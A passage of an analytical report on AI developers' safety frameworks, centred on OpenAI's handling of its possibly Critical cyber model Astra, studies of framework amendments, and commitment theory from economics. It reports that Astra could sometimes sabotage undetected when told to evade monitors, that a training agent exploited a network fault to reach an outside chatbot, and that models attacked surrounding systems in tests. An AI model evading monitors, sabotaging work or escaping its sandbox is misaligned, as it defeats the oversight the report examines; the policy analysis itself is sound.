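|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | Pauses Astra activities that do not meet new security requirements |
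| 18 August | Says it will revise the framework | Reports a two-week pause in some training; its largest planned run is on hold |
| 28 August | Judges the new requirements to be in place for its largest run | Restarts that run; holds back some smaller experiments |
| 1 September | Confirms that Astra is Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release | Prepares to release Astra |
| 3 September | Releases Astra | Limits access to its most advanced cyber abilities |

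On 7 August, OpenAI stopped only the Astra development work that did not meet the new requirements. Eleven days later, a significant number of training and testing jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

During the two-week pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In this type of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra as the reasons for slowing down. The company used the time to strengthen and attack its own research systems and to extend its monitoring. At a press briefing the same day, it stressed that the new measures were more than a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.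 On 1 September, however, OpenAI said it had paused after the breach to harden its training systems.

These explanations could both be true, but how much credit the framework deserves depends on which mattered more. OpenAI did not give the dates of the pause, so it may have begun before anyone knew that Astra was close to Critical. A company whose model has just broken into another firm has strong reasons to stop and repair its systems, even without a published framework. None of the four announcements between 7 August and 3 September mentions the duty to halt.

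Other changes in OpenAI's behavior are easier to trace to the framework's threshold. After deciding that Astra might be Critical, the company extended compulsory monitoring from Astra's training and testing to all other uses of the model with tools. It also required its strictest security for work on Astra.

The evidence for the Critical finding was strong. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to take control of the computer running the browser. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to move from an ordinary user's account to full control. OpenAI could have kept calling the result uncertain, at least until after the release, but chose not to.

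Its evidence that the safeguards were sufficient is harder to judge. When testers tried to trick the model into forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted a model to attack surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 per cent of cases when its normal safeguards were off, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but under version 2, staff are supposed to choose a passing mark for each safeguard, and the announcement gives Astra's scores but not the passing marks. A refusal rate of 91.5 per cent could be enough if other safeguards catch the remaining attempts, or far too low if an attacker can keep trying.

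OpenAI also disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage without being caught. The company argued that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was less likely to attempt sabotage unprompted. That is a reasonable argument for release, but it relies more on the model's good behaviour now that one of the checks on that behaviour is less reliable.

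### What the safeguards cost

In its August announcement, OpenAI estimated that monitoring, one of its new safeguards, added roughly 20 per cent to the computing used to run the monitored models, though the figure varied widely between jobs. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because the estimate covers only monitored work. If that work took 30 per cent of a company's computing, the overhead would come to 6 per cent of the total.

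It still means more lost work than a short pause. On a fixed supply of computing, an overhead of 20 per cent cuts the amount of monitored work by about 17 per cent, or two months' worth in a year, whereas the pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks. A company with spare money can buy more computing to make up the difference, but this may take a while when every large developer wants more.

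The monitoring overhead also continues after a model crosses the threshold. A company builds a secure training system once and then has to maintain it, but the cost of monitoring rises with every additional use of the model. OpenAI accepted a significant further cost when it extended monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools. So the pressure to weaken a commitment, for example by gradually monitoring less, may not fall as much after the threshold as it would if building the safeguards were the main expense.

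The other drawbacks have no published figures. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also warned users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security. Initially, it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity.

### The revision that has not appeared

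OpenAI said on 18 August that it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards throughout training and release. It told reporters that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. In April 2025, it had expected to make this update before that happened.

OpenAI appears not to have published a successor to version 2 by early December 2026. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and that it was working on a framework to codify such practices. It gave early guidelines, which it expected to change. On 18 November, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a summary of its practices from training to release. A model must now pass a safety review before OpenAI moves it from research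 to internal use, or from internal use to public release. According to 日本時事新聞, the company may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard.

OpenAI has thus changed its practices considerably, mostly by making them stricter, but it has not yet changed the commitments in its framework. The new practices cover research models, which is where the July breach happened. However, the company describes them in blog posts and can change them without publishing a new version of the framework. When its next model becomes Critical, the framework still requires OpenAI to halt until it has specified a standard, and it has not yet specified one.

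OpenAI had also reorganised the people who do this work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, and described the change as streamlining before a sale of shares. OpenAI denied this on 18 August, saying the team still existed, with leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement who all reported to the company's head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams had taken charge of areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report by then.

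The disagreement may be about what counts as a team. It is hard to say whether the change weakened OpenAI's work, and the company still identified its first possible Critical model about a week later. Either way, OpenAI did not need to amend its framework to make the change, because version 2 assigns the formal duties to the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership and does not name a preparedness team. The company can therefore assign more or fewer people to the work without changing the framework.

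### How far the promise held

OpenAI's behaviour in August is consistent with partly keeping a costly promise. It reported its suspicion about Astra within a day, stopped some work, held back its largest run and accepted a large continuing expense. It did not use the rival clause to excuse itself. The Midas Project's claim that commitments are dropped whenever they conflict with a release is too strong for this case, since several commitments delayed this release.

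On a strict reading of the duty to halt, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra by 7 August and not resumed until it had written the Critical standard. OpenAI could answer that the new security requirements it issued that day were the standard, or that the duty began only on 1 September, when it confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. On this last reading, the duty began and ended on the same day, and the largest run had restarted four days earlier. Each reading has some support in the text, so no one can say with confidence that OpenAI breached it, which is a serious defect in a rule meant for the most dangerous models.

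New information explains part of the gap. OpenAI learned from the breach how its models could slip through a service that staff used to install software, and it could hardly have written a rule about that in 2025. But many of the measures it introduced in August strengthened ones it had already listed for High models, such as isolating jobs from one another, restricting internet access and monitoring agents. It could have published a rough standard for Critical models based on that list and improved it later.

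A later incident gives a reason to doubt the standard OpenAI chose. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot, 日本時事新聞 reports. The monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began to check it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. In August, it had said it expected staff to pause such activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI then accepted another delay, stopping training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, and added two further layers of protection. The monitoring worked, but the isolation OpenAI had judged good enough to restart its largest run had failed, to a limited extent, in just over three weeks.

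OpenAI stopped this second time because of a specific fault, and no threshold or promise required it to. Together with the July breach, this suggests that OpenAI is willing to stop for a week or two when it can see that something is broken. Neither episode shows what OpenAI would do if a model were dangerous but nothing was visibly broken and adequate safeguards would take a year to build.

Leaving part of the promise unspecified also changes when a company will want to amend it. In the earlier numerical illustration, the developer lost 10 by amending early, so a developer that could avoid the pause at a loss of 8 by not declaring a crossing would never amend. The same holds if the promise does not say which safeguards are enough and the developer is free to choose a standard it can meet at a loss of 8. This may be why OpenAI could let its expected revision slip past its due date. OpenAI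 did bear a similar loss in delays and computing, but it settled the amount in August 2026, after it had seen both what Astra could do and what it would lose by holding Astra back.

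## Do amendments cluster near threshold crossings?

Anthropic loosened its security standard eight days before activating the safeguards that the standard describes. OpenAI reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity without amending its framework. Critics often claim both that amendments mostly weaken the frameworks and that they happen near threshold crossings. The argument about thresholds needs both claims to be true, but separating them helps show which company's case is more typical. If every company loosened its rules a little each January, for example, the first claim would be true and the second false.

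### How often amendments weaken

The most detailed evidence on the direction of amendments comes from *Silent Revision*, a September 2026 study by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute. Zhu collected 43 files containing the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks, along with the companies' own explanations of their changes. Seven developers had revised their frameworks at least once. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, one commitment at a time.

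Zhu counted as a commitment any statement that a company must, will, intends to or may do something. He looked for each commitment's counterpart in the next version and recorded whether it had been strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or left unchanged. A change was material only if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company (for example, by replacing "will" with "may"), what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result.

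Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75 per cent) became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere in the next version. The share stays between 67 and 78 per cent if any one company is left out. It was above 90 per cent in OpenAI's revision of April 2025 and in Anthropic's of February 2026. Zhu traced about 540 commitments in the older versions, so the 230 make up roughly 43 per cent of the total.

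The 75 per cent figure excludes the 173 new commitments Zhu found, a third of which are in Meta's 2026 revision. If every new commitment counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 48 per cent of all changes. Zhu also counts a commitment as weakened if one part became stricter and another looser. Without these mixed cases, the share falls from 75 to 70 per cent.

Every change also has the same weight in the count. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. That counts as one weakening, as does the loss of a promise to pause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary by an outside reader, describes the April 2025 version as more sensibly structured than its predecessor and much better on the danger of misaligned models inside the company, but not much of a commitment. For the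 same revision, Zhu counts 30 commitments weakened, 2 strengthened and 10 added. Both assessments can be right, because OpenAI could have made the framework clearer while weakening its commitments.

### What the companies' explanations leave out

Zhu mainly asked whether someone who read only a company's explanation of a revision would learn what had changed. Companies published explanations for eight of the twelve revisions. The four unexplained revisions were all xAI's.

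The companies failed to report 252 of 392 changes, or 64 per cent, if an explanation must identify a change and its direction. The figure falls to 30 per cent if an explanation only has to mention the kind of commitment that changed. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision shows the difference. The company had defined one AI research threshold partly by an example, a doubling of the rate of progress seen from 2020 to 2024. It removed the number and the dates, leaving only a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. A reader of the announcement would know that the definitions had changed but would be unlikely to guess that one had become vaguer.

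Even the strict reading is fairly generous. Anthropic did not mention removing its promise to delete model weights, but Zhu counts the removal as reported because the general explanation of version 3.0 covered promises of that kind. Under this reading, 58 of the revision's 86 changes still count as unreported, even though Anthropic's explanation is more than 14,000 words long.

Companies reported weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. On the strict reading, they failed to report 70 per cent of weakenings and 52 per cent of strengthenings. Zhu thinks this fits organisations that publicise what they add and say less about what they loosen, but does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears, with 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings unreported. So the companies usually mentioned the general area in which a rule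 had weakened, but less often said which way it had moved.

Anthropic's Claude first coded 710 rows, each covering one commitment. Zhu reviewed 244 of them individually, checked a sample of the rest, and later re-examined 249 where repeat runs had disagreed with the recorded codes. No other person coded the texts independently. Two further Claude models coded a sample of fifty rows, and their codes closely matched Zhu's on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction. Agreement on whether the company had reported the change was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

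The finding that most changes weaken commitments is therefore better supported than the finding about reporting. In the sample, the share of weakenings was 77 and 78 per cent in the two models' coding and 85 per cent in Zhu's. But the two models come from one family and followed one person's instructions, so they may share a mistake that comparing their results would not reveal. The documents Claude coded also include the policy of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

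### What other reviewers found

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median framework scored 18 per cent. They noticed weakening at xAI and Google DeepMind, which Zhu's counts also show. In xAI's August 2025 revision, Zhu counted 17 commitments weakened and 10 strengthened. One of the commitments lost was to have outsiders try to break xAI's safeguards.

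The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covered the index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the weakened pledges as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

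The index assesses the most important promises directly, whereas Zhu's count weights every change equally. Its summary is too broad in one respect, though. Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause, but OpenAI's framework still included an instruction to halt development at the Critical level, alongside a clause about rivals that weakened other duties. The institute is also an advocacy group. Techkoll reports that it and its chair, Max Tegmark, have criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, and companies score better on one of the index's indicators if they endorse a public statement on superintelligence. However, the outside experts gave the grades, and they found the same direction of change as Zhu.

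The first claim therefore has good support for commitments that already existed, but none of these reviews tests the second. Zhu's only comparison over time splits the revisions at 1 January 2026, when California's law took effect. Weakenings made up 78 per cent of revisions before that date and 72 per cent after it. No published study appears to have compared the dates of amendments with the dates of threshold crossings.

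### The dates side by side

Anthropic and OpenAI have together announced at least five threshold crossings. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule one out, and on 10 November 2026 it reported meeting its AI research threshold. OpenAI first treated a model, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology on 17 July 2025. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, and on 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra.

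The table compares each amendment with the nearest threshold crossing by the same company. Each amendment's direction is based on Zhu's counts where Zhu traced the revision, and on the company's main changes otherwise. A clause counts as about to bind if the company had good reason to expect that it would have to comply within a few months.

| Amendment | Date | Gap to the company's nearest crossing | Direction | Was the changed clause about to bind? |
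|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 219 days before | Mostly weaker | Not yet |
| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 52 days before | Mixed | Yes: the promise to define the next level |
| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 8 days before | Weaker | Yes: security against insiders |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 259 days before | Mostly weaker | Partly: one AI research threshold was close, but the costliest duties were further off |
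| Anthropic 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 222 days before | Mostly weaker | Partly: the AI research threshold |
| Anthropic 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 195 days before | Stronger | No |
| Anthropic 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 168 days before | Mixed | Unclear |
| Anthropic 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 125 days before | Mostly weaker | Yes: the AI research threshold |
| OpenAI 2 | 15 April 2025 | 93 days before | Mostly weaker | Partly: biology duties were close |
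| Google DeepMind 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | No firm crossing date | Not coded | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | No firm crossing date | Mostly weaker | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | No firm crossing date | Mostly stronger | Unclear |
| Meta 2 | 7 April 2026 | No firm crossing date | Mixed, with many additions | Unclear |
| xAI | 20 August 2025 | No firm crossing date | Mostly weaker | Unclear |
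| xAI | 30 December 2025 | No firm crossing date | Mostly stronger | Unclear |
| xAI | 30 June 2026 | No firm crossing date | Mostly weaker | Unclear |

The rows for Anthropic and OpenAI initially appear to support the argument. All nine amendments came before the nearest crossing. The two closest to a crossing, Anthropic's versions 2.1 and 2.2, each removed or loosened a provision that was about to matter. After the crossing in May 2025, Anthropic did not amend its policy for nine months, as one would expect if the pressure eases after a threshold is crossed.

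Each of these patterns also has an ordinary explanation. Anthropic's 2026 amendments all came after the midpoint between its two crossings, so the nearest crossing was necessarily the later one. Version 3.0 came only ten days after that midpoint. The quiet nine months could reflect how long the rewrite took, as Karnofsky had been pushing for it since February 2025. Anyone who fills in the last column already knows when the crossings happened, and may be tempted to say that a clause was about to bind whenever a crossing soon followed.

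OpenAI's amendment is hard to classify for a different reason. It removed one duty that models were approaching and strengthened another. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company stopped tracking persuasion when its recent models had already reached the "medium" level, one below high. OpenAI seems to have dropped the category as its models approached the next threshold. But the same revision added a duty to write a Safeguards Report in biology, where a threshold crossing followed 93 days later.

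### How much chance alone would produce

Suppose an amendment counts as near a crossing if the two are no more than 30 days apart. Each crossing then has a 61-day window, and the five windows together cover about 305 days. The 30 months to December 2026 contain about 913 days, so a third of all dates are near a crossing.

Four of the best-known amendments are Anthropic's versions 2.2, 3.0 and 3.4 and OpenAI's version 2. Three of them fall inside a window, but chance alone could explain this. If the dates were random, each amendment would have a 1/3 chance of falling inside. The probability would be (1/3)⁴, or 1/81, for all four and 4 × (1/3)³ × (2/3), or 8/81, for exactly three. At least three would therefore fall inside about 11 per cent of the time (9/81).

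Two of the three matches are also irrelevant to the argument, because they pair Anthropic's amendments with OpenAI's crossings, which did not trigger any duty in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's version 3.0 came 19 days after OpenAI's February 2026 crossing, and its version 3.4 came 30 days before OpenAI's August crossing. If every amendment in the table is counted, the apparent cluster disappears, because only three of the sixteen fall inside a window, and about five would be expected to by chance.

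It makes more sense to compare a company's amendments with its own crossings, and only Anthropic has enough of both. Its two windows, the second cut short in early December, cover about 13 per cent of the 30 months. If its eight amendments were timed at random, about one would be expected to fall inside a window, and exactly one did, version 2.2. The chance of at least one doing so is about two in three. Three matches would have been more suggestive, since three or more would occur by chance only about 7 per cent of the time.

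But thirty days may be the wrong window. If the argument is right, a company will amend once it expects a crossing, which could be many months ahead. Four of Anthropic's eight amendments (versions 2.1, 2.2, 3.3 and 3.4) came within the 180 days before a crossing. But these longer windows cover 39 per cent of the period studied, and if the amendments were dated at random, at least four would fall inside them about 39 per cent of the time. The argument gives no basis for choosing one window over another, and someone who tried enough of them could find a cluster in random dates.

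These calculations also treat the amendments as independent events. But versions 3.1 to 3.4 revised a policy that Anthropic had just rewritten, and a rewrite often needs corrections. The eight amendments therefore provide less evidence than eight unrelated ones would.

There were probably also more than five crossings. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) mentions several companies that could not rule out biological risks from the models they released in 2025. Each additional crossing increases the share of dates that are near one, so an amendment is more likely to fall near a crossing by chance.

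### The companies also choose the crossing dates

A developer decides both when to amend its framework and when to announce a crossing, and an amendment can change when a crossing occurs. The gaps in the table are therefore less reliable than they look. Anthropic reported meeting its AI research threshold 125 days after making the threshold harder to meet. But if its models had already passed it by 15 July, as METR thought plausible, the true gap was at most seven days, among the shortest in the table.

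Amendments can cluster near threshold crossings simply because both follow the release schedule, so clustering alone does not show that a company wanted to escape a commitment. Whether the amendments weaken or strengthen commitments helps to separate the two explanations, but one or two amendments per crossing are too few to show a pattern.

A list of amendments also misses other relevant changes. On the day GPT-5.3-Codex crossed the High threshold, OpenAI left its framework unchanged but explained why one of the safeguards did not apply. Meta changed its first framework by 28 March 2025 without giving it a new version number. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most capable existing models, and the replacement covered only those that would exceed them. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced in this way, though most of the differences were trivial.

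Some changes that were made without amendments count against the argument. Twenty days after Anthropic reported its second crossing, it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported. It did not amend its policy to do so. OpenAI also tightened its security around Astra without changing its framework. A study of amendments alone would therefore include the loosening before Anthropic's first crossing but leave out the pause after its second.

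### What each explanation predicts

Timing alone can't identify the cause of an amendment, but different causes should leave different patterns.

| Explanation | When amendments should come | Direction | Clauses affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time inconsistency | Before or at the company's own crossing | Weaker | Duties about to bind |
| Learning | After tests, incidents or crossings | Either | Rules the company has recently applied |
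| Rivals' releases | After a rival releases a comparable model | Weaker | Duties that rivals do not share |
| Legal deadlines | Around the date a law takes effect | Towards what the law requires | Matters the law covers |

Framework publications and amendments cluster most clearly around legal and political deadlines. xAI published a new framework on 30 December 2025, two days before California's law took effect. Of its nine material changes, three strengthened a commitment, one weakened a commitment and five were new. Anthropic had published a separate compliance document on 19 December. Earlier, companies had agreed in Seoul to publish frameworks by the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. Seven of the twelve developers published their first framework between 3 and 17 February, and Google DeepMind revised its own on 4 February, forming a much tighter cluster than any around the threshold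 crossings.

A law can loosen a framework as well as tighten it. Microsoft moved from six-monthly to yearly discussions and said this aligned with its regulatory obligations. The EU's code of practice asks for an assessment at least every twelve months. In June 2026, xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often a model could be dishonest in a standard test, and made a general promise instead to decide whether each "systemic risk" (a term used in the EU's AI Act) was acceptable. OpenAI (2026) instead met the new requirements through its separate document for regulators.

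The new laws also give companies another date to consider when timing amendments. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so breaking a promise could lead to a fine from January 2026, when a month earlier it would only have been embarrassing. A company that wanted to keep its options open would have weakened its promises just before the change. xAI's December revision mostly strengthened its commitments, although six months later the company weakened 24 and strengthened 10.

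It is almost impossible to tell from dates alone whether rivals' releases prompted amendments, because releases are so frequent. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from July 2026, covers new models from OpenAI, xAI and Meta. OpenAI's public release came the day after Anthropic's version 3.4, but with so many releases that month, nearly any amendment would have fallen close to one. The content of the amendments is more informative. Anthropic in October 2024, OpenAI in April 2025 and Google DeepMind in September 2025 each added a provision that lets it take other developers' conduct into account. Three similar provisions within a year suggest that worry about competitors influenced what the companies wrote, even if it did not determine when they wrote it.

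Learning explains some of the record well. Anthropic wrote version 2.0 after its first year of running the tests. Eleven days after reporting that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework. Learning might also loosen rules more often than it tightens them, because the companies wrote their first frameworks with little experience and may have made them too specific. Google DeepMind, for example, may have dropped the doubling from its threshold because nobody could measure it. If early rules were mostly too precise, honest learning would remove more of them than it added, and Zhu's 75 per cent would count less heavily against learning as an explanation.

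Time inconsistency makes the most specific prediction about clauses. Anthropic's May 2025 amendment fits it best, because a duty was about to apply and the company loosened only the part it might not have met. The February and July 2026 amendments fit in some respects, but the February amendment came long before the crossing, and by the July amendment the duty no longer included a pause. OpenAI's record fits poorly because its framework didn't change in the months before Astra, though a company that can wait to write the required standard has less reason to amend.

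A better test would compare clauses within the same revision. If time inconsistency drives the amendments, duties about to bind should weaken more often than the other duties under review. A busy release schedule or a general drift towards looser rules would affect both groups, so neither could explain a difference between them. Zhu has published the coding for all 710 rows, with the original wording. A researcher would still have to add the date on which each duty was likely to fall due, preferably without seeing whether it had weakened, and code Anthropic's May 2025 amendment, which is not among Zhu's twelve pairs. That amendment was of little use to a study of unreported changes because Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit.

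## How much freedom to amend is worth keeping

Most of the changes that Zhu traced weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. But some of those commitments were worth dropping because they turned out to be flawed, such as OpenAI's repeated capability tests and Anthropic's safety buffer. The companies wrote these rules before they had a model near the thresholds, so they had to guess what the tests would show.

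A rule that nobody can change may also require something useless or harmful. Suppose a developer promises to stop all work on any model that can find unknown flaws in well-defended software. It builds such a model when a rival is three months from releasing a similar one. The software's makers could use the model in those months to find and repair the flaws, but the promise forbids it. Or suppose the developer promises to pause until a test shows that a model is safe, and the test gives no clear answer. The pause would then never end, even if the model were harmless.

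Kydland and Prescott's answer was that a plan can specify in advance what to do in each circumstance. King (2004), then governor of the Bank of England, argues in *The Institutions of Monetary Policy* that nobody can list all the circumstances. A rule can state beforehand how to adjust to each result of a more exact measurement, but people also learn things they could not have described earlier, and a permanent rule would stop them from using that knowledge. King cites George Mason, who hated paper money but did not want the American constitution to forbid it, because "he could not foresee all emergencies".

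A company that just wants to escape a duty can make the same argument. Economists have proposed several ways to allow justified changes to a commitment while limiting the temptation to abandon it.

### Putting a stricter person in charge

One proposal is to give the decision to somebody with stricter priorities. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, because the public then expects less inflation. But such a banker does too little for employment after a large shock, so the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

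Suppose society wants zero inflation and a certain level of employment, and its loss is the sum of the squared misses from these two targets. Employment falls short of its target by 1 on average, and each year a shock moves it up or down by 2. The public understands the banker's incentives, as in the earlier inflation model.

| Who sets policy | Average inflation | Share of each shock offset | Society's average loss |
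|---|---|---|---|
| A banker with society's priorities | 1 | One half | 4 |
| A banker who gives inflation twice the weight | 0.5 | One third | 3.47 |
| A banker who cares only about inflation | 0 | None | 5 |
| A banker with society's priorities and an inflation target of −1 | 0 | One half | 3 |

A moderately strict banker does better than one with ordinary priorities, but an extremely strict one does worse than either. The last row follows a later proposal in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*. Under this proposal, society does not change the banker's priorities, but sets the inflation target below the rate it wants by the amount it expects the banker to overshoot. This removes the excess inflation without weakening the response to shocks.

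For a safety framework, Rogoff's idea would mean giving the final say on amendments to an officer or committee that cares more about avoiding catastrophe than the company's managers do, though it still considers other goals. But the managers may be able to replace or overrule that officer or committee, as OpenAI's leadership can with its Safety Advisory Group. King makes the same objection to delegation in general, arguing that it only relocates the problem because a government can fire the banker or rewrite the contract.

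A shifted target would be a threshold set below the level at which the danger is thought to begin. If a developer tended to recognise six months late that it had crossed a threshold, setting the threshold six months early would cancel the error. But outsiders would have to know how late the developer tended to be, and the developer would have to be no more lenient towards the new threshold than the old one.

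### Letting the company override the rule at a price

Susanne Lohmann added an override to Rogoff's proposal in 1992. Debelle and Fischer (1994) explain in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* that the government can overrule the strict banker, but only at a cost. Overruling would be worth that cost only after a large shock, so the banker avoids being overruled by responding proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones.

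The equivalent for a developer might be a safety officer whom the chief executive can overrule only by accepting a loss of 20, perhaps from a public explanation that damages the company's reputation. If the company would lose 5 by pausing, the officer can insist on the pause. If it would lose 40, the chief executive will overrule the officer whether or not the pause makes sense.

A fixed penalty for overriding a commitment works better for a central bank than for an AI developer. In Rogoff's setting, the temptation to create surprise inflation is much the same every year, so an unusually strong wish to overrule the banker signals an unusual shock. Near a capability threshold, the temptation itself may be unusually strong. A fixed penalty would then let through the amendments it was meant to stop and block many small, harmless corrections.

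An override can also make people doubt a promise that would otherwise have held. In *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, Obstfeld (1991) studied governments that promise to keep their exchange rate fixed but can change it if they accept political damage. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages to make up for it, and keeping the rate fixed would then put many of them out of work.

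In a simple version of Obstfeld's model without shocks, a devaluation is worth 1 to the government if workers expect the exchange rate to hold, and 9 if they expect it to fall. If devaluing carries a political penalty of 5, the government keeps its promise in the first case and devalues in the second, so either expectation comes true. Obstfeld concludes that an escape clause can in principle be better than a permanently fixed rate, but can also lead to a far worse outcome.

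If two developers each promised to pause unless the other seemed about to continue, each might invoke that exception only because it expected the other to do so, even though neither had learned anything new about the danger.

Obstfeld adds that the penalty for an override has to fall on the policymaker personally, because a penalty that falls on society does not correct the policymaker's incentives. A clause that made the company spend less on safeguards whenever it amended its framework would mostly penalise the public.

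### Setting a limit and leaving the rest free

A third approach leaves the decision with the same people but restricts their choices. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) considers a central bank that knows something about the economy that the public does not, and is tempted to claim every year that conditions justify a stimulus. It finds that, under fairly general conditions, the best solution is for the legislature to cap inflation and let the bank choose freely below the cap. The cap should be lower when the temptation is stronger, and if the temptation is strong enough, the bank should have no discretion at all.

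*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) reaches a similar result for people who are tempted to overspend but may also have good reasons to spend. For many kinds of need, the best rule sets a minimum level of saving and lets people choose any amount above it.

For an AI developer, the equivalent might be a minimum delay after a model crosses a threshold. Suppose the right delay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 weeks, and only the developer knows it. The developer always wants to wait 3 weeks less than it should, though it cannot wait less than zero. The harm is the square of the error in weeks.

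| Rule | Average harm if the developer wants 3 weeks less | Average harm if it wants 6 weeks less |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed delay of 6 weeks | 12 | 12 |
| No rule | 7.5 | 24 |
| The best minimum delay | 6, with a minimum of 3 weeks | 12, with a minimum of 6 weeks |

With the smaller bias, the developer does the least harm under a minimum delay, more with complete freedom, and the most under a fixed delay. The 3-week minimum sets the delay whenever the right delay is less than 6 weeks, and the right delay in those cases averages exactly 3 weeks. With the larger bias, a 6-week minimum always sets the delay, so the developer has no freedom left.

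Amador and colleagues explain why the limit should apply to the most extreme requests. Somebody who asks for more spending than any real need could justify is acting on temptation, so refusing the request loses nothing. Slightly smaller requests are harder to interpret, but the best limit applies to some of those too. A developer that wants to release a model immediately might need no delay or a delay of 3 weeks. An outsider can't tell which, and the rule treats both cases alike.

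The result has exceptions. Amador and colleagues note that complete freedom may be the best rule if very large needs are common enough. In *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, Ambrus and Egorov corrected two of Amador and colleagues' results by showing that the best arrangement can include "money-burning" even for the person with the greatest need, meaning a sacrifice that benefits nobody. A developer with an exceptional reason to go ahead might likewise prove it by giving up something valuable.

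The case for freedom in both models also depends on private information. Athey and colleagues point out that if the bank has no private information, society can write the best rule itself and need not give the bank any discretion. The same would apply to a developer if outsiders could check all its evidence. Much of that evidence is still private, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. Wider access for outside testers would therefore weaken the case for letting the developer decide.

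### A decision that may come only once

All these ideas come from settings in which people learn from repeated decisions, but a developer may cross its most dangerous threshold only once. The bank in Athey and colleagues' model sets policy in every period, forever, with a new and unrelated shock each time. If a legislature sets a real bank's cap slightly wrong, it can watch what happens for a few years and correct the cap. Nobody has watched many developers cross a threshold for automated AI research, so there are no good estimates of how biased developers are or how long the right delay usually is. Calculating the minimum delay in the example required both numbers.

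The argument for a limit holds even when a decision is made only once. Amador and colleagues' basic model has one spending decision, and a minimum level of saving still helps. When a threshold is crossed only once, the main loss is the chance to correct a bad rule. Related decisions may not offer much chance to correct it either, because shocks often persist from one period to the next, a case that Halac and Yared study for government budgets. For developers, a test that gives ambiguous results for one model may well do so for its successor.

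Waiting too little is also a worse error than waiting too long, because it could lead to a catastrophe that nobody can undo, while a developer can end an unnecessary pause. If waiting too little did four times as much harm as waiting too long by the same amount, the best minimum delay in the example would rise from 3 weeks to 6. But an unnecessary pause could also do lasting harm if a less careful rival took the lead during it, which would lower the best minimum delay.

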